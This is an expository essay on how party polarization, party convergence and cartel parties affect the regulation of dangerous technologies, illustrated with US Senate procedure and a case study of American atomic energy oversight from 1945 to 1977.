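# Party Politics and the Governance of Dangerous Technologies

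## Parties, polarization and what counts as strong governance

Governments regulate some technologies because an accident or misuse could kill large numbers of people or do damage that lasts for generations. The classic examples are nuclear weapons and reactors, and others include industrial pollution and, more recently, artificial intelligence. In a democracy, parties shape these rules because they pick the candidates, organize the legislature and decide which bills reach a vote. People who want strict rules for dangerous technologies therefore have to deal with parties, and they make two different complaints about them.

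One complaint is that the parties are too alike. If the leaders of both major parties favor a technology, a voter who wants it slowed or stopped has nobody to vote for, and the question never comes up at an election. In 1950 a committee of the American Political Science Association argued more generally that the two major US parties were too similar. The textbook chapter *Party in Government* describes how the committee wanted parties distinct enough to give voters a clear choice and cohesive enough for the winner to carry out its program.

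The other complaint is that the parties are too divided. When a law needs votes from both parties and they agree on little, no law passes, and the technology develops under existing rules. The political scientist Frances Lee notes in *Insecure majorities* that this is the usual explanation for the unproductive Congresses of recent decades, though she thinks it is incomplete. Her review article *How party polarization affects governance* (2015) describes the effect on policy as "drift" and finds little evidence that polarization has pushed policy to extremes or systematically favored left or right.

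Both complaints can hold in the same country in the same year. Parties that fight bitterly over taxes may agree entirely about reactors.

### Four things people call partisanship

Much of the confusion comes from vocabulary. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) points out that scholars use "polarization" for ideological distance, hostility, conflict among politicians and conflict among the public. Everyday uses of "partisan" make these separate conditions even harder to tell apart.

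In its strict sense, "polarization" means that the parties' policies move apart while each party becomes more united. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) reports a small but significant increase in the distance between politicians' positions across 21 high-income countries. The distance is large in Spain, Italy and Sweden and small in Canada and Australia, and in the United States it has grown among both politicians and the public. These are averages over many issues, so parties that are far apart overall may not differ at all on a particular technology.

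Rivalry for office can be fierce even between parties that want the same policies. Lee argues in *Insecure majorities* that the American parties now compete for control of Congress at near parity, which they did not do for most of the twentieth century, and that this alone gives them reasons to quarrel. In *Partisan Conflict Separate from the Policy*, an interview in the Los Angeles Review of Books, she compares this to a close election in a single district, where the campaign is nasty even though the candidates may well be moderates.

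The best example of rivalry without much policy distance is the Gilded Age, the last quarter of the nineteenth century in the United States. Elections were extremely close. Grover Cleveland won the presidency in 1884 with 29,214 more votes than his opponent, according to Macmillan's *Electoral Politics After Reconstruction*, a history textbook, and both parties bought votes. Members of Congress voted with their own party so regularly that the standard statistical measures rank some of these Congresses among the most polarized ever. Historians, however, describe two parties that offered few alternatives on national policy. Lee's *Patronage, logrolls, and polarization* (2016) explains how both can be true: a large share of the party-line votes concerned jobs, local benefits and control of offices, which each side wanted for itself. A count of party-line votes therefore cannot by itself separate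 policy disagreement from rivalry. The example is imperfect, because the party opposing the president often held at least one chamber of Congress, and there were no opinion surveys to measure how much voters disliked each other.

That dislike is the third condition, which political scientists call affective polarization. They usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", a survey question that asks people to rate each party from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. In interviews for the American National Election Study, the average rating that partisans gave the opposite party fell from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024, as Good Authority reported in *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025). The comparison with 1978 is a little rough because the wording changed in the 1980s from "Democrats" and "Republicans" to the parties themselves, but this does not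 affect the drop since 2016.

Researchers disagree about how separate this dislike is from policy. Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes argue in a much-cited article, summarized on a University of Arizona page on voters, that group identity explains the hostility better than disagreement over issues does. Morris Fiorina's *What About Affective Polarization?* (2024) argues that voters have noticed the parties moving apart, and that people generally feel less warmly toward those who disagree with them, so a low score may simply reflect disagreement. Fiorina also doubts that low scores amount to hatred. He cites a survey by Eitan Hersh in which 17 to 20 percent of baseball fans in the northeastern states objected to their child marrying a fan of the rival team, close to the share of partisans who objected to a son- or daughter-in-law from the other party. Fiorina is persuasive that the language of hatred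 is overheated, but a voter can still dislike the other party and agree with it on a given question, such as reactor safety.

The last of these is divided control, or divided government, in which one party holds the presidency and the other holds one or both chambers of Congress. It can occur however close or far apart the parties are. From 1955 to 1961 the Republican president Dwight Eisenhower faced Democratic majorities in both chambers, only a few years after the political scientists' committee had complained that the parties were too similar. Divided control returned under very different conditions in November 2026, when Democrats won both the House and the Senate while Donald Trump, a Republican, had two years left as president, as NPR reported in *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026).

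When the parties are far apart on policy, someone trying to pass a law needs to change the bill. That may achieve nothing if the trouble is rivalry, because the minority objects to the majority getting the credit.

### Four tests of strong governance

Governance of a technology is strong when the rules are binding, enforced, lasting and aimed at the actual hazard.

A binding rule creates a legal duty, unlike a company's pledge or a government's guideline. Enforcement requires someone to look for violations and impose penalties large enough to matter, so even a strictly worded ban fails this test if it has no inspectors. A lasting rule survives a change of government and the loss of public interest. One can judge this properly only in hindsight, but a rule's legal form gives a clue. A new president can cancel a predecessor's executive order alone, whereas repealing a statute takes another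 statute. The fourth test, aim, is whether the rule controls the thing that does the harm or only something that resembles it.

In a hypothetical country, people fear that someone will use a DNA printer, a machine that assembles genetic material to order, to build a dangerous virus. The legislature passes a law requiring a license to sell any printer heavier than fifty kilograms. Forty inspectors have the power to shut sellers down, and they close two firms in the first year. The law expires after three years unless the legislature renews it. It is binding and enforced, but it is not lasting, because a legislature that had lost interest could end it by doing nothing. It also misses the hazard, because the danger of a virus depends on its genetic sequence and not on the weight of the printer. Several firms already sell twenty-kilogram printers, which the law doesn't cover.

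If campaigners then get the expiry date removed, the law passes a third test, but the country is no safer. It may even be worse off if legislators believe they have dealt with the problem and see no reason to return to it.

A strict or strong law is not necessarily a good one. A permanent, well-enforced ban on all DNA printers might pass all four tests, but it would also shut laboratories that develop vaccines. The tests measure how firmly rules control a hazard, not the rules' drawbacks or whether the hazard justifies them. A person who thinks a technology's benefits outweigh its dangers can therefore agree that a law is strong and oppose it for that reason. A mild rule can also be strong. Requiring sellers to check every order against a list of known dangerous sequences would burden them little, and if they could not evade the requirement, it might do more than the licensing law did.

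### The American thresholds

Whether American parties can produce rules like these depends a good deal on how many votes they have. A bill must pass the House of Representatives, which has 435 members, and the Senate, which has 100, and then go to the president, who can sign or veto it. Each stage where someone can block a bill is called a veto point, and the number of votes required varies by stage. The numbers below assume that every seat is filled and every member votes.

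| Decision | Votes needed | Votes that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a bill, once debate is over | 218 in the House; 51 in the Senate, or 50 plus the vice president | 218 in the House; 51 in the Senate, or 50 if the vice president does not break the tie in favor |
| Ending Senate debate on a bill | 60 senators | 41 senators |
| Consenting to a treaty | 67 senators | 34 senators |
| Overriding a veto | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate | 146 in the House or 34 in the Senate |

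In the House, a simple majority can close debate and then pass a bill. *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, a report by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, explains that Senate rules contain no motion by which a simple majority can end debate and move to a vote in favor of a bill. Opponents can therefore delay a bill indefinitely, which is called a filibuster. To stop them, sixteen senators file a motion for "cloture", and the Senate normally votes on it two days of session later. If sixty senators agree, the bill gets at most thirty more hours. Most bills can be filibustered twice, first on the motion to take the bill up and again on the bill itself.

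Opponents of a bill rarely need to make long speeches. A senator can now simply object, as Mesa (2026) explains in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*. According to the Congressional Research Service, the threat of a filibuster may lead the majority leader to keep a bill off the floor, or its sponsors to accept changes they dislike. So the sixty-vote rule can weaken laws that pass as well as block others, and a list of failed bills will understate its effect.

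The U.S. Senate's *About Filibusters and Cloture* dates the first cloture rule to 1917, when ending debate took two thirds of the senators voting. The Senate lowered this to three fifths of all senators, or sixty votes, in 1975. Laws from the early atomic age therefore faced a higher formal bar than laws do today, although senators seldom tested it. In the four decades after 1919, the Senate invoked cloture only five times. Under exceptions to the modern rule, a simple majority can confirm nominees and pass budget "reconciliation" bills, which deal with taxes and spending under strict limits. A tax on a hazardous activity might fit within those limits, but a licensing system for reactors or AI models very probably would not.

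The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes the separate procedure for treaties. The president submits the treaty to the Senate, where the Committee on Foreign Relations can report it to the full chamber or take no action. Consent then requires two thirds of the senators present and voting, and the House has no vote. The president, not the Senate, ratifies the treaty afterwards. But amendments and reservations need only a simple majority, which gives a treaty's opponents another way to block it. Fifty-one senators can attach a condition that the other country will not accept or that leaves the treaty without two-thirds support.

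The veto is the hardest obstacle to overcome. The chamber where the bill began votes first on an override, and if fewer than two thirds of those voting support it, the bill dies without going to the other chamber, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate* (2015). The Service's *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes* (2013) counts 233 regular vetoes between 1961 and early 2013, of which Congress overrode 37, or 15.9 percent.

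Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, their largest majority since 2009, according to *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026). If they all vote together, they can confirm or reject nominees without Republican help. They need four Republicans to reach the sixty votes that end debate on an ordinary bill, and eleven, plus two thirds of the House, to override a veto. A majority could lower the sixty-vote threshold by setting a new precedent, but Democrats disagree about doing so, and Chuck Schumer, whom they kept as leader on December 1, has not committed himself. Mesa points out that the change would achieve little for now, since Trump keeps his veto until January 2029. A more modest package from the Democrat Jeff Merkley and the Republican Steve Daines, which needs 67 votes, would let bills with support from both parties pass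 by simple majority and keep the sixty-vote rule for the rest.

### Parliamentary systems and coalitions

In a parliamentary system, such as Germany's or Sweden's, voters elect the parliament, and the parliament determines who governs. The chancellor or prime minister stays in office only while a majority supports the government or at least tolerates it. These systems therefore rarely produce the usual American form of divided control, in which the executive faces a hostile majority that cannot replace it. Second chambers can complicate this, as in Germany, where the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, can block some kinds of law.

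Parliamentary systems are often governed by coalitions. Suppose that four parties win 42, 36, 13 and 9 of a hundred seats. The largest can govern with the party that holds 13, and that smaller party can demand a policy in return for joining, such as the closure of a certain kind of plant. The partners usually settle such terms before they take office and write them into a coalition agreement. Only the partners have to agree, so a party with 13 seats may get a policy that most of the other parties dislike. The coalition can pass the bill with its 55 votes, whereas the American Senate requires 60 votes to end debate on most bills.

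A parliamentary majority can pass a binding rule more easily than Congress can, but the rule is also easier to repeal. A later coalition needs only 51 seats to do so, whereas the filibuster and the president's veto make an American statute hard to repeal as well as hard to pass. How long a parliamentary rule lasts therefore depends more on whether the next government wants it.

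## The argument that the parties are too alike

People who complain that the parties offer no choice on a dangerous technology usually have something like this argument in mind:

1. The parties want the same voters or the same donors, so their positions on the technology converge.
2. Once their positions have converged, alternatives to the shared policy stay off the political agenda.
3. With no opposition party objecting to the policy, its mistakes go unexposed.
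4. So regulation of the industry stays weak.

The argument combines claims from several writers, none of whom was mainly concerned with dangerous technology, and the claims fit together less well than the list suggests.

### Why parties might converge

The argument usually starts with the economist Anthony Downs, who assumed in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957) that politicians want office for its income, prestige and power, and choose policies purely to win votes. He placed voters on a scale from 0 to 100, with one party at 25 and the other at 75. If most voters sit near the middle, both parties move toward 50. Each loses some supporters at its own end, who stay home because they no longer see much difference between the parties, but it gains more in the center.

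Suppose nine voters care only about how strictly the government regulates reactors, where 0 means no rules and 100 means a ban. Their preferred positions are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90, and each votes for the nearer party. With the parties at 25 and 75, each gets four votes and the voter at 50 is undecided. If party A moves to 40, it wins that voter and the election, five to four. Party B can then win five to four by moving to 55, which is closer to 50 than A is. The parties keep moving until both stand at 50, the position of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other. Neither can then gain by moving alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Government as economic actor* applies this idea to a similar two-party contest. Political scientists call the result the median voter theorem and, according to Hindmoor's *Anthony Downs and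 the Spatial Theory of Party Competition*, routinely link it to Downs.

Convergence between the parties does not favor lax rules. If an accident frightens the public and the median voter moves from 50 to 80, both parties move to 80. Voters still have no choice, because both parties now support the same strict rules.

The argument relies on donors to explain why parties that are alike would also be lax. Downs thought it rational for most people to stay ignorant about policy, because a single vote almost never decides an election. In his account, parties need money, television time and local organizers to persuade these uninformed voters, and one way to get those resources is to sell policy favors. Downs did not claim that the same firms buy favors from both parties, but a firm that cannot predict the winner has an obvious reason to do so, and AI industry money now reaches candidates of both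 American parties.

Downs did not think convergence was inevitable, because parties do better by staying apart when voters cluster at two extremes. Suppose that 45 voters want almost no rules, 45 want something close to a ban and 10 are in the middle. A party that moves to the middle can win all 10 of those voters, but if 15 of its old supporters stay home in protest, it loses 45 to 40.

In *Downs and Two-Party Convergence*, Grofman (2004) lists more than a dozen assumptions behind the convergence result and argues that dropping almost any one of them is likely to leave some distance between the parties. Primary elections, for example, can keep candidates apart. In a model by McGann that Grofman describes, voters are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 100 and join whichever party has the closer median member. The membership splits at 50, so the median members are at 25 and 75, and candidates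 who need those members' votes have a reason to stay away from the center. Grofman also points out that when a congressional seat switches parties, the new member's voting record can differ hugely from the old one's, even though the district is the same.

This is good evidence that American parties are not alike in general, but overall voting scores are averages and can hide agreement on a single technology. Grofman notes that parties often compete by stressing the subjects on which voters already trust them. A party that does this can differ sharply from its rival on crime or health care and still have no reason to say anything distinctive about reactors.

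In *Changing Models of Party Organization and Party Democracy*, Richard Katz and Peter Mair (1995) proposed a different explanation for why parties grow alike. They argued that party memberships had failed to keep up with the cost of campaigning, so parties used their position in government to vote themselves public subsidies. The subsidies often depended on past election results, which helped existing parties and hindered new ones. Losing parties kept their share of the money, and usually some patronage and broadcasting time, so defeat hurt less than it once had. The established parties came to resemble a business cartel, a group of firms that limit competition among themselves. They still fought elections, but mainly over who would manage things better. Katz and Mair's examples include the Swiss Federal Council, whose seats the four main parties shared out, and American district maps that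 protect incumbents.

Downs's parties are alike because they compete so hard, whereas cartel parties are alike because they have partly stopped competing. The difference matters to anyone trying to change policy, because persuading the median voter ought to move both of Downs's parties but might do little to a cartel whose members do not much fear losing. Parties that rely on public money should also depend less on industry donors, so the cartel thesis is in some tension with the claim that firms buy favors. Blyth, in *Globalization and the Limits of Democratic Choice*, puts more weight on the expense of campaigns, which he thinks gives established parties an interest in a tacit electoral cartel.

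*The Cartel Party Thesis* (Katz and Mair, 2009) restated the idea after much testing and criticism, and *The Problem*, the opening chapter of their later book, describes competition between parties as largely a show. Herbert Kitschelt, the best-known critic, disputed the thesis in *Citizens, politicians, and party cartellization* (2000) and later argued that parties had if anything become more responsive to citizens, citing the decline of clientelism, the exchange of personal favors for votes. That is a fair point about parties as a whole, but it doesn't rule out a cartel on a subject that few citizens follow.

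Parties also sometimes agree because the evidence is good, which is a much simpler explanation than theories about donors or cartels. For example, neither major American party campaigns to put lead back into gasoline.

### What stays off the agenda

The claim that party agreement removes alternatives from politics comes mainly from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in *The Displacement of Conflicts* (1960) that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". A modern society contains far more possible conflicts than its politics can handle, so whoever chooses which ones it takes up has a large influence on the outcome. Sometimes both parties suppress a controversy because neither would survive it. Anyone who wants to prevent a conflict can also make sure that no public body has the power to act on it, so people with complaints have nowhere to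 take them.

With a dangerous technology, the parties might argue at length about where to build the plants and who should pay for them, but never about whether to build them. Voters could still form their own opinions, but Ware argues in *Party* that citizens depend on party leaders to make sense of the divisions in society and have no other major source of guidance when the leaders don't provide it.

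Schattschneider's theory, however, does not require the parties to be alike. He argues that an intense conflict crowds out weaker ones because starting a new fight means breaking up the alliances formed for the old one. Parties locked in such a conflict may therefore neglect reactor safety as much as parties that agree about everything. Making the parties more distinct would not by itself put reactor safety on the agenda, and could make it a lower priority.

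New parties can also raise issues that the old ones ignore. Katz and Mair expected cartels to provoke challengers who promise to break them up. They mention the Green parties as well as the far right, although they thought the established parties could absorb many of the Greens. How well challengers do depends on the electoral system. Downs explained that proportional representation lets a small party win some seats and bargain its way into a coalition, whereas winner-take-all elections tend to leave two large parties. Grofman adds that the two American parties often collude on rules that hinder newcomers. The lack of alternatives is therefore a more serious worry in the United States than in most of Europe.

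An issue may be missing from party politics because the parties suppressed it, or because hardly anyone cared. To tell the difference, one would have to find people who tried to raise the issue and see what stopped them. Schattschneider's explanation looks strong if a committee chair refused them a hearing or a court ruled that they had no right to sue, and weak if they held public meetings and nobody came.

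### Who finds the mistakes

Schattschneider also led the American Political Science Association committee that complained in 1950 that the parties were too similar. Its report, *Toward a More Responsible Two-Party System*, contains the classic case for a distinct opposition. In the opening part, *The Need for Greater Party Responsibility*, the committee called on the opposition party to criticize the party in power and develop the alternatives that give voters a real choice. The committee warned that when coalitions that cut across party lines regularly make policy, voters can hardly hold either party responsible. After a reactor accident, for example, voters might turn to the opposition and find that it had voted for the same safety law.

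The committee also thought that a party with a definite program could better resist pressure groups, because it could judge their demands against that program. It did not want the parties to disagree about everything, and it predicted that clearer programs would make debate more reasonable without driving the parties further apart. American parties have since become much more distinct, but few people would say that debate has become more reasonable.

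Other political scientists disliked the report from the start. Some wanted the association to suppress the draft, and most academics concluded that the project was a mistake, according to the publisher's summary of Wickham-Jones's *Whatever Happened to Party Government?* Kirkpatrick (1971) asked in the subtitle of *Toward A More Responsible Two-Party System* whether the report was political science, policy science or "pseudo-science". The association later returned to the subject in a joint task force with the group Protect Democracy, but with a different idea of responsibility. APSA and Protect Democracy (2023) describe responsible parties as ones that hold back from using their full powers, which reflects a concern about parties that fight too hard.

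A more direct objection is that opposition can come from inside a party. Downs's model excludes this because he defined a party as a team whose members share identical goals, which he said he did to leave out internal power struggles. The parties of 1950 were much less united. The committee quoted Senator William Borah's remark from 1923 that any man who can carry a Republican primary is a Republican, whatever he believes. The committee considered this looseness a defect, but it allowed a legislator who doubted the leadership's policy on a technology to attack that policy and remain in the party. The cohesion the committee wanted would have given voters a clearer choice at elections but made this kind of dissent harder between elections.

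Factions do need the means to object. A senator who doubts a reactor design needs the safety data and some way to question the people who approved it. If supporters of the technology hold every seat on the committee that sees the data, as critics came to say of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a sceptic elsewhere in the chamber may not know enough to challenge them. Katz and Mair thought cartel parties also restricted internal dissent, because their leaders can bypass local activists and appeal directly to individual members. In both situations an opposition party would be useful, provided it could see the evidence.

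An opposition party is not always a good critic either. It may object to a sound rule simply because the government proposed it, as one would expect from Lee's account of rivalry for office. It may also complain that the rules are too strict.

### From agreement to weak rules

Even if nobody corrects the government's mistakes, some of them might be rules that are too strict. The lack of correction therefore doesn't by itself explain why the mistakes would mostly favor the industry.

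Schattschneider (1957) suggested an answer in his presidential address to the association, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*. He argued that utility owners, government contractors and manufacturers of military supplies are acutely aware of what the government does, while most other people see it from a distance. A reactor company notices at once when a rule costs it money. The people living near the reactor may not find out that a rule was too lax until something goes wrong, so until then nearly all the complaints come from industry. This imbalance makes the conclusion much more plausible, but it would exist even if the parties disagreed. An opposition party helps only if it has some reason to speak up for people who are not yet following the issue.

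Agreement between the parties should make rules last longer, because no incoming government wants to repeal them. An attentive industry has the most to gain by influencing how a rule is enforced and what it covers, since a small inspection budget or a narrow definition of the hazard attracts little notice. So when the parties agree under industry influence, the likely result is a durable law that controls the wrong thing or that nobody enforces. If they agree on a well-aimed rule, their agreement protects it from repeal.

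Katz and Mair estimated that party cartels were most developed in Austria, Denmark, Germany, Finland, Norway and Sweden, and least developed in the United Kingdom. If cartels produced weak regulation, dangerous industries should have been regulated more loosely in those six countries than in the United Kingdom. Germany, which shut its last power reactors in 2023, does not fit that prediction well. However, one country and one industry are too little evidence to decide the question, and a policy that began with challengers from outside the cartel would be consistent with what Katz and Mair expected.

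### Agreement because right, agreement because captured

An industry has captured a policy when it effectively controls the officials and politicians who are supposed to regulate it. Parties may agree because of capture or because the evidence is good, and the two kinds of agreement look the same on election day. The difference shows in how the parties reached their position and what they do when the evidence changes.

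Suppose both parties in the hypothetical country that worries about DNA printers hold that small printers need no license. If legislators adopted this view after laboratories tried and failed to make a virus on a small printer, the tests probably persuaded them. If they held it before anyone had run a test, and the manufacturers had already begun donating, there is more reason to suspect that the donations influenced them. The order of events is not conclusive, because companies also give money to politicians who already agree with them. It is better to compare legislators who have received donations or have a printer factory in their district with legislators who have neither. If both groups vote the same way, the money probably had little direct effect on their votes, though it may have influenced the party leaders or experts they follow.

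Another comparison is with regulators in a country that imports all its printers and so has no manufacturers to protect. If experts there also conclude that small printers are safe, capture becomes a less likely explanation, unless they relied on the same company-funded research.

The parties' response to bad news is probably the clearest sign of why they agree. Suppose a research team makes a dangerous virus on a twenty-kilogram machine. Parties that had relied on the evidence should hold hearings, pay for another team to repeat the experiment, and change the law if the result holds up. If they instead suppress the report, cut the team's funding and leave the law alone, their agreement was not based on evidence. The agreed policy may still have been correct, since a captured party can be right by luck.

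Over a longer period, one can also count regulators' mistakes. Honest regulators can be expected to make some rules too strict and others too lax. If their errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, nineteen or more out of twenty known mistakes would favor the manufacturers only about once in 50,000 times. But the count is easy to bias, because an accident draws attention to a lax rule, while the harm from an overly strict one may go unnoticed. For instance, a strict rule may prevent a vaccine that nobody knows was possible. Anyone doing the counting therefore has to search for overly strict rules as well, and the manufacturers will usually be willing to point them out.

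## Atomic energy in the United States, 1945 to 1977

From 1946 to 1977, Congress handled almost all atomic energy matters through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which included senators and representatives from both parties. The committee oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency that built the country's nuclear weapons, promoted reactors and, from 1954, also regulated them. The committee's members disagreed about many things, but for most of those years hardly any of them doubted that the United States should build reactors soon. Their record is therefore a fair test of the argument that agreement between parties produces weak rules.

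### How one committee got the atom

On September 6, 1945, a month after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a joint congressional committee to study how to develop and control atomic energy. The Senate agreed three weeks later without debate, but the resolution died in the House, where allies of President Truman, a Democrat, took no action on it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), they wanted to keep the subject in existing House committees, which Democrats controlled, and in the hands of the military.

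On October 3 two Democrats, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, introduced the administration's own bill, which the War Department had written. It would have created a powerful commission, closely tied to the military, to run all atomic research and production. The House sent the bill to its Military Affairs Committee, where the War Department had allies. But senators argued over which of their committees should take it, because some feared that choosing the military one would suggest that atomic energy was good only for war.

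Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, secured Vandenberg's support, and on October 22 the Senate set up a special committee with the power to write legislation. Vandenberg argued for keeping it small, partly because he thought the executive branch would be more willing to trust a few senators with secrets, and the Senate chose eleven members. McMahon became chairman, although senators who favored the May-Johnson bill tried to have the post filled by seniority.

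The House committee approved the May-Johnson bill in November, just as the White House was having second thoughts. The bill made it hard for a president to dismiss the commissioners, and Truman privately withdrew his support. In December McMahon introduced a rival bill that would create a civilian agency, let the president remove its commissioners, and set up a joint congressional committee to oversee it. The special committee approved an amended version unanimously, and the Senate passed it on June 1, 1946. In the House, supporters of the May-Johnson approach tried and failed to send it back to the Military Affairs Committee for "further study", and the House passed it 256 to 79. Truman signed it on August 1 as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

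The main disagreement was over military or civilian control, with a good deal of rivalry between committees, and it did not follow party lines. May, Johnson and McMahon were all Democrats, and McMahon could not easily have got his special committee without a Republican's help. Members of Congress barely discussed the joint committee. In the House they worried that the new agency would keep atomic patents from private business or fail to protect atomic secrets. Clare Boothe Luce, a Republican from Connecticut, said that many members disliked the agency's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" but feared for national security without it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this unease may be why they accepted such a powerful committee to oversee the agency.

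### Eighteen members and their secrets

The joint committee had nine members from each chamber, and no more than five of each nine could belong to the same party. A party could therefore hold at most ten of the eighteen seats, however well it did in elections. A motion needed a majority of all eighteen, so the larger party could win a party-line vote only if all ten of its members voted together. It seldom tried to win votes this way. Craig Hosmer, a Republican member from California, said in 1960 that the committee made every effort to write reports that all its members could accept.

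Congress gave the committee exclusive jurisdiction over bills mainly about atomic energy. It was also the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could send legislation to the floor. On most subjects, a bill has to get through separate House and Senate committees, and a conference committee then settles the differences. The joint committee sent the same text to both chambers at about the same time. If they still passed different versions, its own members made up the conference, but this happened with only four of its annual authorization bills between 1958 and 1977. The arrangement removed several points where a bill could be blocked. The committee's only serious rivals left in Congress were the appropriations committees, which controlled the money.

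Much of the committee's power came from its access to information. The 1946 Act required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and members insisted on hearing about decisions before the AEC made them. Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work in 1954. A 1951 provision required the AEC to notify the committee of any plan to share secret atomic data with another country thirty days before acting on it, which gave members time to block the plan. The committee also had about twenty staff, when the law allowed most standing committees ten.

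Members of Congress outside the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy knew much less than those on it. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator, sat on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out after he joined the joint committee in 1971. In 1974 Congress passed a bill that required the joint committee's members to report to their own chambers every year. The Atomic Energy Commission did not object, but thought that public hearings and its own reports to the committee already served the purpose.

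The committee was rather passive in using these powers until 1949, according to Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal's 1961 study, on which the Congressional Research Service relies. The committee then began pushing a willing but cautious AEC to expand its programs, and by the late 1950s it was making policy itself. Before John McCone became head of the AEC in 1958, senators on the committee obtained his assurance that he shared their view of how to run the agency. He later supported the committee's programs even when they conflicted with the president's budget policy. According to Power Magazine, the AEC also learned to use the committee as protection from the White House. An agency and an overseer allied in this way have little reason to look for each other's mistakes.

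### Public power against private power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made atomic energy a government monopoly. By 1954 there was broad political support for civilian reactors. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, the official history of the agency that now regulates American reactors, Walker and Wellock (2010) attribute this support mainly to fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead, not to a shortage of electricity. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to build and run reactors under license. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage these companies and to protect the public from radiation, so the same five commissioners had to promote the industry and regulate it.

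The parties fought over how to get the reactors built. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC under the Republican president Eisenhower, wanted private utilities to pay for the plants, while the government helped with research and lent them fuel free for seven years. The Democrats, who controlled Congress from 1955, thought this too slow and wanted the government to do more. In 1956, two Democrats on the joint committee, Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore, introduced a bill ordering the AEC to build six pilot plants, each with a different design. Congress narrowly defeated it.

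Personal dislike between Strauss and Clinton Anderson, the Democratic senator who chaired the joint committee, made matters worse. They had been on bad terms since 1953, when Strauss opposed a plan for the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority to sell electricity to AEC sites. Strauss later infuriated Anderson by withholding information from the committee on the ground that he also advised the president in confidence.

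The two parties disagreed about who should own the reactors and how fast to build them. Neither proposed building fewer, or waiting until engineers knew more, even though all the conditions for vigorous opposition were present: divided control, a real policy difference and leaders who could not stand each other. Schattschneider's point about the power to define the alternatives fits this case very well.

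Even so, the quarrel did some good for safety. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor meant to produce more fuel than it uses, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June Strauss appeared before a House committee that accused private industry of doing nothing. To prove otherwise, he said he had been invited to the reactor's groundbreaking on August 8 and intended to go, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit.

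The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed what the experts had concluded. The joint committee demanded their report. The AEC offered it only if the committee would keep it confidential, and the committee refused. On August 2 the AEC approved a "conditional" permit by three votes to one. Walker and Wellock quote Commissioner Harold Vance, who admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program".

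Anderson responded with legislation that made the expert committee permanent and required publication of its reports on license applications and a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them in 1957 because Anderson had attached them to an insurance bill that it badly wanted. Anderson, a Democratic chairman who felt deceived by a Republican appointee, had done roughly what the political scientists of 1950 hoped an opposition would do. But he had depended on Strauss's slip and on a commissioner willing to talk, and his own side was demanding faster construction. Walker and Wellock count the joint committee's impatience among the reasons the AEC put development ahead of unresolved safety questions.

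Anderson also asked his staff whether Congress should take regulation away from the AEC altogether. They advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people.

### Insurance for an accident nobody could price

The insurance bill became the Price-Anderson Act of August 1957, named after Anderson and Representative Melvin Price. Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, far more than they offered any other industry, but a severe accident might cost much more. The chairman of Consolidated Edison said his company would build its Indian Point plant near New York City but would not load the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem. General Electric threatened to stop work on a reactor it was already building.

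Under the Act, the government promised another $500 million per accident and capped liability at the total. The AEC had at first opposed a fixed limit because nobody could reliably estimate the damage. According to Walker and Wellock, Anderson chose the figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid writing the industry a "blank check". Congress could vote more money afterwards.

If an accident had done $2 billion of damage, the victims would have shared $560 million and had to ask Congress for the other $1.44 billion. The owner would have owed none of that remainder, which weakened its financial reason to prevent the worst accidents. Without the Act, however, a bankrupt utility might have paid its victims far less than $560 million. The Act was a sensible way to compensate people after a moderate accident, but it did little to prevent a severe one. Walker and Wellock consider it a regulatory measure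 in effect, though the motive for it was largely to promote the industry.

### How strong the rules were

Control of nuclear materials does well on the four tests. The rules were binding, and for years the government owned the material itself, which is about the strictest enforcement possible. The rules were also well aimed. Rosenthal and Stern (2019), in a passage reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, describe obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium as the hardest step in making a bomb. The 1954 Act, much amended, is still in force.

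Secrecy was just as tight but less useful. It was supposed to keep other countries, above all the Soviet Union, from building a bomb. Rosenthal and Stern think it failed because Soviet spies had penetrated it during the war and the Soviet Union had plenty of capable scientists. Besides, the bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the greatest secret, that such a bomb could work.

Reactor safety is harder to judge. The rules were certainly binding, since nobody could run a reactor without a license, but they were less definite about what an applicant had to prove. Designs varied so much that the AEC judged each one separately. It would let construction begin if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk, and the owner could settle remaining questions before applying for a second license, to operate the plant. In their history of the AEC's early regulation,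 Mazuzan and Walker find that the agency persistently tried to protect the public without imposing rules that would hold the industry back. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby called unnecessary regulation "our great hazard".

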